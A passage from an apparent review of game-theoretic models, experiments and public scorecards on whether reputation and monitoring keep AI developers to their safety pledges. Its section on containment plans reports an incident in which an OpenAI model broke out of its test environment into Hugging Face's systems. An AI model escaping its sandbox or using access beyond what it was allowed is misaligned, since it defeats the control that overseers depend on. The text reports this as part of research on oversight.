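In a race of a million steps, by contrast, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so nearly all of a developer's payoff comes from income. If safe play costs 1 and nobody finds out about unsafe play, a developer facing a safe rival earns 2.4 per step by playing unsafe and 1 by playing safe. If observers expose unsafe play half the time, the 2.4 falls to 1.2, and safe play then earns more if the risk of disaster is above one in six. Publicity in this model therefore encourages safety when developers compete slowly for customers, but not when they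 race for one large prize.

That conclusion depends on an exposed developer keeping the prize. If exposed developers instead lost it and nobody else received it, the result could change. With s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 50%, safe play would spread if an unsafe winner lost the prize more than 56% of the time. A winner that still depends on outsiders' goodwill may be in roughly this position.

Han and colleagues also find cases in long races where society would gain from more risk-taking and less monitoring. This finding deserves little weight as advice about dangerous AI, because they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. Even when they let a disaster spread, it reaches only other participants in the race.

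### Pledges with penalties

Developers might restrain each other if observers cannot. In a second paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) add a safe developer that slows itself down somewhat to punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down. It could do so by reporting the rival to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to work with it. This reduces unsafe play in the dilemma zone, sometimes even when it slows the punisher as much as the rival. However, punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses unsafe play where the risk is low and the developers would gain from speed. Rewards for safe rivals avoid this drawback but usually reduce unsafe play less in the dilemma zone.

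A system of pledges could separate the two situations. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let each pair of developers agree before the race to play safe. The agreement stands only if both accept it, and only those who accept it can be punished for playing unsafe. There are five strategies:

1. Pledge, play safe if the rival pledges too, and punish a rival that breaks its word.
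2. Pledge and play safe on the same terms, but leave punishment to others.
3. Pledge and play unsafe anyway.
4. Refuse to pledge and play unsafe openly.
5. Refuse to pledge but play safe.

The fourth strategy dominates at low disaster risk, the first in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and the fifth at higher risks. Pledges therefore reduce unsafe play mainly in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At a disaster risk of 60%, unsafe play is less common with pledges than with punishment alone for most levels of punishment. At 75% and 90%, safe play dominates with or without pledges.

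Whether cheats survive depends on how much punishment slows them and the punisher. Suppose unsafe play has a speed of 1.5, and punishment slows the cheat by 1 and the punisher by 0.3. The cheat now moves at 0.5 and the punisher at 0.7, so the cheat loses the race. If punishment slows both by 1, the punisher stops and the cheat still wins, though much later. Han and colleagues find that when punishment is this inefficient, some developers pledge and cheat. They suggest targeting the violator's public reputation as one solution. Punishment by an outside institution has similar results, but it reduces unsafe play in the dilemma zone less when the penalties are weaker.

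This agreement has two features that most AI pledges lack. First, it is mutual. A developer that has pledged can still play unsafe against a rival that has not, so it never gives up the race to that rival. A promise to pause whatever competitors do lacks this protection, which may help explain why Anthropic withdrew its own. Second, each party can see whether the other is cheating. If most violations went unnoticed, the third strategy would escape most of its punishment. Han and colleagues do not test how much monitoring their result needs.

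### The press as a public source

The most direct model of a public track record includes users but not the race between developers. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) ask whether press coverage alone, with no regulator, could make safety profitable. One of their examples is a Google search feature that, in May 2024, suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. Google adjusted the feature after the advice spread on social media and then in the press.

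The model has a population of developers and a population of users. In each encounter, one developer offers a product to one user. A safe product costs the developer c more than an unsafe one, and the developer gains b whenever the user adopts the product. The user gains u from adopting a safe product and loses h from adopting an unsafe one, where h is larger than u.

Users cannot tell the two apart, but they can follow one of two news sources. A careful source investigates developers and identifies them correctly with probability q, at a cost k to the user. (Here q stands for accuracy, not the false-alarm rate.) A careless source is free, and its recommendations are random. The payoffs are:

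| User's strategy | User's payoff if developer is safe | User's payoff if developer is unsafe | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −c | 0 |
| Always adopt | u | −h | b − c | b |
| Follow careless source | 0.5u | −0.5h | 0.5b − c | 0.5b |
| Follow careful source | qu − k | −(1 − q)h − k | qb − c | (1 − q)b |

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues study this with two methods, which give largely the same results. The first uses replicator equations, which describe very large populations where each strategy grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the average. Half the developers start out safe, and the users start evenly split among four strategies. The second simulates 100 users and 50 developers who imitate one another and sometimes experiment, with 100 runs for each setting.

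The press can keep developers acting safely and users willing to adopt, but cooperation collapses if the careful source is too inaccurate, or if checking or safety costs too much. With b = 0.4 and q = 0.9, cooperation survives safety costs of up to about 0.25 and checking costs of up to about 0.35. Higher costs of either kind require a more accurate press.

Even when cooperation survives, it keeps rising and falling. Users first turn to the careful source, which makes safety profitable. Once most products are safe, checking is no longer worthwhile, so users adopt everything without it. Unsafe developers then exploit these users and multiply until checking is worthwhile again.

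The outcome also depends on where the population starts. In one example, lasting cycles follow if 50% of developers are safe at the outset, but starting with only 45% leads to a collapse in which all developers are unsafe and no user adopts. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% ended in collapse. In the simulations, random experiments by individual players let the population escape this state.

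The cooperation rate, which averages how often developers are safe and how often users adopt, was 0.54 across all starting points. This rate alone is a poor measure of safety, because it would be 0.5 if every developer were unsafe and every user adopted anyway. But if the collapsed cases score close to zero, the others must average nearly 0.9, which requires at least about three-quarters of developers to be safe.

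### How accurate the press must be

The payoff table also gives the accuracy that the press needs. If all users follow the careful source, a safe developer earns qb − c and an unsafe one (1 − q)b. Safety therefore pays when

(2q − 1)b > c.

If safety costs a quarter of what adoption is worth (c/b = 0.25), q must exceed 0.625, a fairly modest requirement given that a coin toss would give 0.5. The factor 2q − 1 is the detection rate, q, minus the false-alarm rate, 1 − q. The same difference limited what reputation could achieve in the repeated-game inequality. If the press caught only 20% of unsafe developers and wrongly accused 5% of safe ones, safety would be worthwhile for developers only if it cost less than 15% of the value of adoption.

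The number of users who check is a more serious constraint. Those who adopt everything, adopt nothing or follow the careless source treat safe and unsafe developers alike, so only followers of the careful source reward safety. If they make up a share x of all users, the condition becomes

x(2q − 1)b > c.

With c/b = 0.25 and q = 0.9, at least 31% of users have to check. If fewer than a quarter do, even a perfectly accurate press is not enough.

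### Why good conduct weakens the demand for checks

Whether users check depends in turn on how many developers are safe. Call that share y. Compared with adopting everything, following the careful source spares the user most of the harm from unsafe products, but it sometimes warns against a safe product and it costs k. Checking is the better choice when

qh(1 − y) − (1 − q)uy > k.

With invented values of u = 1, h = 2, k = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the condition becomes 1.8 − 1.9y > 0.1, so users stop paying for checks once about 89% of developers are safe. Making the checks free raises that threshold only to about 95%, because the source still gives false warnings. If fewer than about 27% of developers are safe, users do better to refuse every product than to pay for checks, and a population in that state can easily stay there.

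With these values and c/b = 0.25, neither side gains by changing its behaviour when 89% of developers are safe and 31% of users check. Making safety cheaper lowers the share of users who need to check but doesn't raise the share of safe developers, because developers' incentives depend on how many users check and users' incentives depend on how many developers are safe. Greater harm to the individual user does raise the share of safe developers. If the harm from an unsafe product were 20 instead of 2, users would keep checking until about 99% of developers were safe.

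Real cycles could be worse than those in the model, where the careful source is always available at the same price. A newspaper or testing group that loses its funding during a quiet period may have dismissed its investigators by the time users want them back. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also assume that each user follows a single source, and that sources differ in effort but not in bias. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users more realistically, letting them deal with the same developer repeatedly and vary how often they monitor it. In that model, stronger punishment of unsafe developers makes safe development more attractive in the long run, while weak enforcement allows unsafe strategies to persist or even dominate.

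### What the models leave out

All these models simplify who the developers are. A company that changes its strategy barely affects the others in a population of 50, but among five leading developers it changes a fifth of the field. Its rivals will notice and may respond deliberately, so foresight matters again. In the short race of Han and colleagues, having more than two teams enlarges the dilemma zone and eliminates the zone where safe play spreads unaided, because it becomes more likely that at least one team cuts corners and wins.

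In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) find much less unsafe play when a few developers have many connections and most have few, but hardly any change when all have the same number. They suggest that regulators could influence the whole field through a small minority of participants. Newer studies replace the simulated imitators with players who make their own decisions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses people, while *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses language models and also extends the race to more than two companies.

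The models also treat safety as a choice between two options, whereas developers' pledges vary widely in strictness. Suppose the careful source reports only whether a developer kept its own pledge. A developer that keeps a strict pledge earns qb − c. One that keeps a weak pledge gets the same favourable coverage but spends less on safety, so it earns more, and weak pledges spread through imitation. To prevent this, the press would have to judge the pledges themselves as well as whether developers kept them.

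Finally, users in the media model check to protect themselves. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not cover harm to society at large. If most of the harm falls on other people, h is small even when the total damage is enormous. In the example above, reducing h from 2 to 0.2 makes users stop checking once about 29% of developers are safe. If h is zero, users never check, and the press can make safety profitable only if users care about what happens to others.

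## Laboratory experiments on visible conduct and cooperation

Evolutionary models assume that players copy the strategies that earn more. Experimenters can test such assumptions by paying people to play similar games and changing what each player sees. One recent experiment puts people in charge of two companies in a technology race. Older experiments use more abstract games but are more relevant to public track records, because they vary how well players can see each other's conduct.

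### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the two-developer race that Han and colleagues had modelled into an online game. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each participant ran a company and raced against one anonymous competitor. In every round, both chose "safe" or "unsafe" development at the same time, under these rules:

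- A safe choice moves the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps.
- Each company earns 1 point in a round if both play safe and 2 if both play unsafe. If they differ, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round.
- The company with the most steps wins 100 points, worth £2. Companies that tie split the prize.
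- A company that wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned. The probability is the share of rounds in which it played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group.

Both companies play the same number of rounds, so whichever plays unsafe more often wins. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, each company expects 59 points if both always play safe. A company that plays unsafe once, against a rival that never does, wins the whole prize at a risk of only 10% and expects about 99 points. If both play unsafe throughout, each expects about 7. Each company therefore has a strong reason to be slightly less safe than its rival, even though both do very badly if both keep doing this.

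Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their predictions, and the data supported neither of the two main ones. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, participants played unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected attitudes to risk to affect play, but participants' choices among six gambles before the race did not predict how they played.

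People played unsafe more often, 64% of the time, when the maximum risk was 10%. This is weak evidence that risk matters, because the researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. That group was also 69% South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant.

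The two researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, a rival's unsafe move made the odds of an unsafe reply about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607), enough to raise an even chance of playing unsafe to about 65%. This estimate applies to a participant who had just played safe and whose position in the race was average.

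The size of this effect is uncertain. A simpler version of the analysis puts the odds at 2.3 times as high. The preregistered type of model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, puts them at only 1.3 times as high, and this estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

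The finding in the study's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support than the finding about rivals' moves. When both companies had just played safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). This result is not significant if the analysis leaves out the participant's first move. Among participants who had just played unsafe, the pattern, if anything, reverses.

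After every round, each participant saw the rival's choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The experiment had no pledges, and no customers, journalists or officials who could treat an unsafe company worse. It is therefore evidence about how visible conduct spreads between rivals, but it did not test whether reputation deters unsafe choices. Its main implication for public track records is that news of one developer skipping a safeguard may lead rivals to skip it too. Even this is tentative, because the experiment had no comparison group in which moves were hidden. People who cannot see a rival's moves may assume the worst and play unsafe more often.

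### Language models in the same race

A month later, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game. They report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that the share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people.

Models with moderate average rates of unsafe play could still behave very differently from people. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe 33% of the time, but it did so on nearly every move when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. People behaved almost the same at 60% and 90%. The researchers sorted the records of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people but only two among Claude Opus 5's records.

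The models were also easy to steer. In those tested this way, changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks increased unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. Behavior in a race between language models may therefore reflect the prompt more than the competition. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similarly large differences between models across 490 high-stakes scenarios built as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side gains by defecting but both lose if both defect. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the action that was best for both sides 98% of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time.

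Pham and colleagues warn against treating models as replacements for human participants. They tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models in the main comparison, so it is unclear how well those models understood the race.

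### When players see only noisy signs

Observers of AI developers rarely see conduct as clearly as the players in the race did. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, tested how much this matters with 240 students at Ohio State University. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 25 points per round if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the other player earned 15. Each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round, and when it ended, the players moved on to new partners.

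In most groups, players saw a noisy number instead of each other's choices. The number averaged 20 if both players had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected. The researchers varied the amount of noise. The setup resembles Green and Porter's model of a cartel.

The detection and false-alarm rates in the table assume that a player treats any number below 19 as bad news. This cut-off is illustrative, since players chose their own. The last two columns show earnings on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone always defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone always cooperates.

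| Noise | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Highest earnings in a symmetric equilibrium | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.845 |
| Low | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.948 | 0.774 |
| Medium | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| High | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.467 |
| No signal at all | – | – | 0 | 0.270 |

Earnings fell with every increase in noise, and each difference was statistically significant. This is the best experimental support for the claim that the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates limits what reputation can achieve. But players earned more than the theory allows when monitoring was poor, and less than the maximum it allows when monitoring was good.

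One explanation for the surprisingly good results under poor monitoring is that some people cooperate even when they have no strategic reason to. In another group, players met a new partner every round, so they had no future together to protect. They still earned 0.418, which is not significantly different from the result with high noise. Long-term partners with a very noisy signal thus cooperated little more than strangers did, though they did significantly better than with no signal.

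This goodwill also declined as players gained experience. All the groups started out with similar earnings, but cooperation then rose in the groups where it can last in theory and fell in those where it can't. In the last game of the session, 85% of players in the first three rows of the table opened by cooperating, compared with 41% in the other groups. AI developers have years of experience with their rivals, so the later games are probably the better guide to their behaviour.

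### Giving the benefit of the doubt

A developer may also break a pledge by accident, for example by missing a publication deadline because a test overran. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), studied accidental errors with 384 people at a Harvard laboratory. Players could pay a cost to give their partner a larger benefit, and each game had a one-in-eight chance of ending after every round. The computer sometimes reversed a player's choice, and everyone knew the probability of this. The partner saw the resulting choice, but not the one the player had intended.

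When the benefit was four times the cost, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when the computer reversed one choice in sixteen, and 59% when it reversed one in eight. Only the higher error rate visibly reduced cooperation. Players also cooperated less when the benefit was smaller. With one error in eight and a benefit only 1.5 times the cost, they cooperated 32% of the time. The theory predicts that cooperation cannot last under those conditions.

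Players coped with errors by being more lenient. In the games with errors where cooperation could last, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 63–77% of the time, compared with 13–42% in comparable games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating, and such lenient strategies were among the most successful. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, reports that Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016.

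But players can exploit leniency. In a survey afterwards, some told Fudenberg and colleagues that they had cooperated at first and then defected, hoping that their partner would blame the computer. A developer could do something similar by describing each missed safety report as an oversight. Observers need to remember earlier cases to catch this. The players seem to have understood this, since 65% used strategies based on more than the previous round when there were errors, compared with 28% when there were none. A public track record could make earlier cases available to observers who would otherwise judge each excuse separately.

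The players in both of these experiments shared the same evidence. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared three versions of one game, in which players saw past choices perfectly, saw the same noisy signal, or each saw a noisy signal of their own. Players sustained cooperation in all three. When the signals were noisy, they used more complex and more lenient strategies, which limited the damage to cooperation.

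This result is more encouraging than those of the evolutionary models in which private opinions destroy cooperation. The findings are compatible, though, because the chains of refusals in those models start with a third person's mistake, which cannot happen in a two-person game.

### When the observer was not the victim

Players in these repeated games react to how someone has treated them. Players in helping games, which test indirect reciprocity, are closer to the position of a customer unharmed by a broken pledge.

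In 2000, Wedekind and Milinski ran a well-known experiment with real money and rules much like those of Nowak and Sigmund's image-scoring model. Players could see whether a potential recipient had helped others in the past, and they gave more often to those who had, as the model assumes.

In 2005, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels varied what players knew about their partners' past conduct. Players who knew nothing about it still helped sometimes, but much less often when helping was expensive. When helping was expensive, players helped more if they learned what the partner had done last time. Whether helping was cheap or expensive, they helped more still if they also learned how the partner's own previous partner had behaved. This extra information lets players excuse a refusal to help a cheat, as the leading eight rules do. A record of AI developers' conduct may need similar context. If one developer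 stops sharing safety research with another, outsiders can judge this fairly only if they know whether the other had broken an agreement first.

These results show that people act on information about how someone has treated others, but not that they will pay to do so. A player in a helping game saves money by refusing to help a selfish partner, whereas a customer who gives up the best AI model can lose money.

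### From students to companies

These experiments involve little money. Participants in the Harvard study earned $22 on average for about 90 minutes. In theory, the total amount matters less than the gain from cheating relative to the value of future cooperation, and an experimenter can set that ratio at any level. Small stakes are a more serious problem where the results depend on goodwill, because it is easy to be kind to a stranger when it costs only a few cents. The cooperation that Aoyagi and Fréchette observed under high noise might largely disappear if it meant a company would lose a major contract.

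How companies decide is probably a bigger difference. Players in the Harvard study took an average of 1.3 seconds per choice, while a developer's decision to release a model may pass through safety staff, lawyers, executives and a board. This review should reduce accidental breaches and hasty retaliation. But a company can reinterpret its pledge, which no player in these games could do. Investors may press managers to match a rival, and employees who disagree may resign or talk to journalists. Which way these differences would shift the results is hard to predict, so the laboratory percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for companies.

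The direction of some effects seems more likely to carry over. Aoyagi and Fréchette found that cooperation falls as signals get noisier. This follows from incentives that companies also face, and companies may well respond to incentives more consistently than students do. Leniency towards a first offence also seems likely to carry over, because it is sensible for anyone judging from unreliable news.

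In every experiment with noise, the experimenter set the noise level, and the players knew exactly how reliable the signal was. AI developers can make the signal noisier by describing tests vaguely or publishing late. If players could choose how clearly others saw their conduct, those who planned to defect would presumably choose to be hard to see, and cooperation might fall further than it did in these experiments.

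A more direct test would add customers to the race game of Fernández Domingos and Han. Some participants would play customers who earn more by choosing the faster company, and the experimenters would vary how reliably these customers learned of unsafe moves. Fernández Domingos and Han propose extending their design to transparency, commitment and monitoring. The participants would still be individuals playing for small sums, but the experiment could measure how much of their earnings customers would give up to avoid an unsafe company when the harm falls on someone else.

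## Scorecards that compare AI developers' pledges with their disclosures

The players in these experiments knew how reliable their signal was. Observers of AI developers often rely on a scorecard, a published rating of several developers against one set of criteria, and have to judge its reliability themselves. How much they can learn from it about the developers' conduct depends on how its makers decided the ratings.

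### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of pledges with disclosures, covering the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. The eight pledges were too vague to score directly, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the pledge to protect model weights into three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access limited to staff who need it.

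For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, the researchers searched documents that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They scored the company 1 if they found enough documentation that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team then settled the rest. About half of the final scores were 1s, so two people scoring at random in that proportion would have agreed about half the time. The actual agreement was roughly halfway between that level and perfect agreement, so the results depend a good deal on the scorers' judgement.

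The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the pledges better. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that the pledge changed anything.

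Among individual pledges, marking AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no such models got full marks. Protecting model weights had the lowest, 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. Parts of the paper give 23% for this pledge because they credit Palantir with all three indicators, while the 17% figure credits it with none. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations.

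Wang and colleagues rejected some of the companies' claims. Salesforce got no credit for a programme that rewards people who report vulnerabilities, because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. But they credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the pledge. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A score of 1 therefore means that a company documented a relevant step, which may fall well short of keeping the pledge.

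### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is much easier to check, because the promised act is a publication. The Midas Project started a tracker of the signatories when the deadline arrived. Twenty companies eventually signed, but METR counted only twelve published frameworks in 2025. Even if all twelve came from signatories, the other eight had missed the deadline and still had not published one. Two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai), still had no framework in the summer of 2026.

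A tracker that only counts documents treats a strict safety framework and a vague one alike, so finding that a developer has a framework is less informative than finding that it has none. Judging the quality of a framework requires experts.

### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses such a panel for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using company documents, investigative journalism, models' results on safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance, and information sharing. Experts graded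 only the domains assigned to them and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domains.

Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety.

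The panel's most important finding about pledges is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided commitments to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A scorecard can support this kind of conclusion well because anyone can compare the old text with the new. It can also inform people about the change who would never read a safety framework. Axios, for example, covered the retreat under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

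The grades hardly reflect the two companies' retreat from their commitments. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic's safety framework a C+ and Meta's a D+, and the July 2026 edition gave them a B− and a C−. Someone who saw only the grades would think that both companies had strengthened their commitments. Reviewers sharply criticised the retreat but also gave credit for detail, such as Anthropic's risk tiers and outside reviews and Meta's analysis of threats.

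Small changes in the overall grades mean even less. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the two editions, which lowered its grade from C+ to C in the results table, though the accompanying text still gives a C+. If five experts grade each domain and one of them marks a company one step (0.3 points) lower in one domain, the company's overall score falls by 0.01. Three such changes would explain the whole decline. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

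### Plans for a model that escapes control

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in frontier AI, assessed what five developers would do if a model tried to escape human control. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, Guidelight used only public material and judged the companies on six practices from its own standard. These include monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, suspending them when suspicious behaviour increases, and arranging independent checks.

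Guidelight was particularly interested in containment plans. Inc. Russia, covering the same report, describes these as protocols, prepared in advance, that specify which permissions the developer would revoke, who could keep working with the model, and when to shut it down completely. Most of the five companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had not published one. OpenAI received the highest mark, 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta received the lowest.

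OpenAI did best, even though it had no formal plan that outsiders could identify, because it had repeatedly suspended work after safety incidents and described what had to happen before work resumed. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, linked the improvement in its rating to an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed more about its containment measures afterwards. This serious failure led to a better score because it led to disclosure, so a developer with an equally good but unpublished procedure and no such incident would have scored lower.

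### What a zero means

The central weakness of scorecards based on public documents is that a zero does not distinguish silence from inaction.

Suppose 70 out of 100 developers follow some safety practice and half of those disclose it. Of the 65 silent developers, 35 follow the practice and 30 do not. Silence therefore lowers the probability that a developer follows the practice from 70% to 54% (35/65), but an observer who concludes that a silent developer does not follow it will be wrong more often than not.

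The probability that a silent developer follows a practice depends heavily on how many of the developers that follow it disclose it. If 95% do, the probability is only about 10%, but if 10% do, it is 68%. A developer that pledges to publish something breaks the pledge by staying silent, but Wang and colleagues note that only one of the eight White House pledges, the one on public reporting, is of this kind. Security pledges are at the other extreme, because describing a company's defences in detail could help thieves. The zeros that eleven companies scored for protecting model weights are therefore weak evidence of poor security, although the five companies that scored above zero show that some disclosure is possible.

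A reader who treats every score of zero as a breach will catch all 30 developers that do not follow the practice (a detection rate of 1) and wrongly accuse half of the 70 that do (a false-alarm rate of 0.5). Under the repeated-game inequality, a patient developer judged by such readers would keep its pledge only if the gain from breaking it were worth no more than 0.82 periods of trust, compared with 5.3 under good monitoring.

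Unlike the developers in that model, a real developer can often prevent the false alarm by publishing what it does. If observers penalise silence, developers that follow the practice have a reason to say so. As more of them do, silence becomes stronger evidence that a developer doesn't follow it. This is probably the best argument for scoring silence as zero, but it holds only if disclosure is easy and honest. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. If six of the 30 developers that don't follow the practice claimed to follow it anyway, about 15% of all such claims would be false.

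The institute treats companies' silence on security differently than Wang and colleagues do. It leaves out investment in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it, and instead looks at how companies assess cybersecurity risks from their models. This avoids unfair scores of zero, but a practice drops out of the grade if no company discloses it.

Companies complain that scorecards overlook their private safeguards. A Google spokesperson said Guidelight's assessment did not reflect the full extent of the company's safety measures. But Google did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing AI risks. OpenAI said it had, and had used, a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending its work or taking it offline.

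Declining to answer a direct question is more informative than never having raised the subject, because a plain "yes" would reveal no secrets. But there can be innocent explanations. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer cited by Inc. Russia, thinks companies may also fear false-advertising suits if they fail to meet overly specific public commitments. That is a better reason for withholding the details of a plan than for refusing to say whether one exists. Scorecards could accommodate the companies' complaint by recording "not disclosed", "declined to answer" and "confirmed absent" separately.

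Some of the index's evidence concerns companies' conduct directly. The current-harms domain includes models' safety benchmark results, reported incidents and the company's response to them. xAI's F in this domain reflects reported harm from its products. Most other domains depend much more on what companies write and how experts interpret it.

### How far the scorecards agree

Observers could trust a verdict more if several scorecards reached it independently. Three have rated information sharing: those already described and AI Lab Watch, run by Stein-Perlman (2025), which tracks companies' actions on extreme risks. The index results here come from the earlier, July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

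| Company | Wang and colleagues | Stein-Perlman | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 35% | A− |
| OpenAI | 100% | 32% | B |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 75% | 13% | B |
| Meta | 75% | 0% | D |
| Microsoft | 75% | 0% | not graded |
| xAI | not scored | 28% | C+ |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 0% | F |

All three scorecards place Anthropic at or near the top, but their scores differ widely. Microsoft and Meta get three-quarters of the available marks from Wang and colleagues and none from Stein-Perlman. Different criteria explain much of this gap. Wang and colleagues gave every company they scored one of the four indicators for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and most of the companies they credited with sharing information on risks got that point for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Stein-Perlman's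 criterion is whether companies share information on incidents, risks and capabilities, and a company can belong to both groups while telling the public very little.

The overall results diverge in a similar way. In December 2024, Meta satisfied 67% of the White House indicators, but the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) gave it an F. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic and Google on the White House indicators but lower than both in the index. The index also covered subjects that the pledges barely touch, such as strategies for existential safety. Guidelight looked at a much narrower set of practices, which probably explains why it gave Anthropic a low mark a month after the index ranked the company first.

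Even assessments from one source can reverse the ranking of companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) scores five companies' safety frameworks and puts Meta first with 36% and Anthropic last with 26%. The institute's companion assessment, *Risk Governance* (2025), puts Anthropic first with 48% and Meta last with 15%. If the two sets of scores count equally, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 37% to 36%, but if risk analysis counts double, OpenAI leads by 35% to 33%.

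Scorecards that agree may not be independent. The index uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI, another organisation that rates developers, for its safety-framework grades, and draws on Stein-Perlman's tracking for safety research. All of them rely on many of the same company documents. It seems safe to conclude that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose more than most of their competitors, but the order among those three is much less certain. An overall grade can easily hide whether a developer kept a particular promise, so an observer who wants to know that needs the entry for that promise.

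### Does being scored change behaviour?

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggests that grades could lead to a race to the top in safety, especially if they are public and seen as legitimate. Many of these projects share that hope, and the first edition of the index also named incentives for responsible development as an aim. Four editions now allow a rough check of whether this is happening. The table gives overall scores on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

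| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
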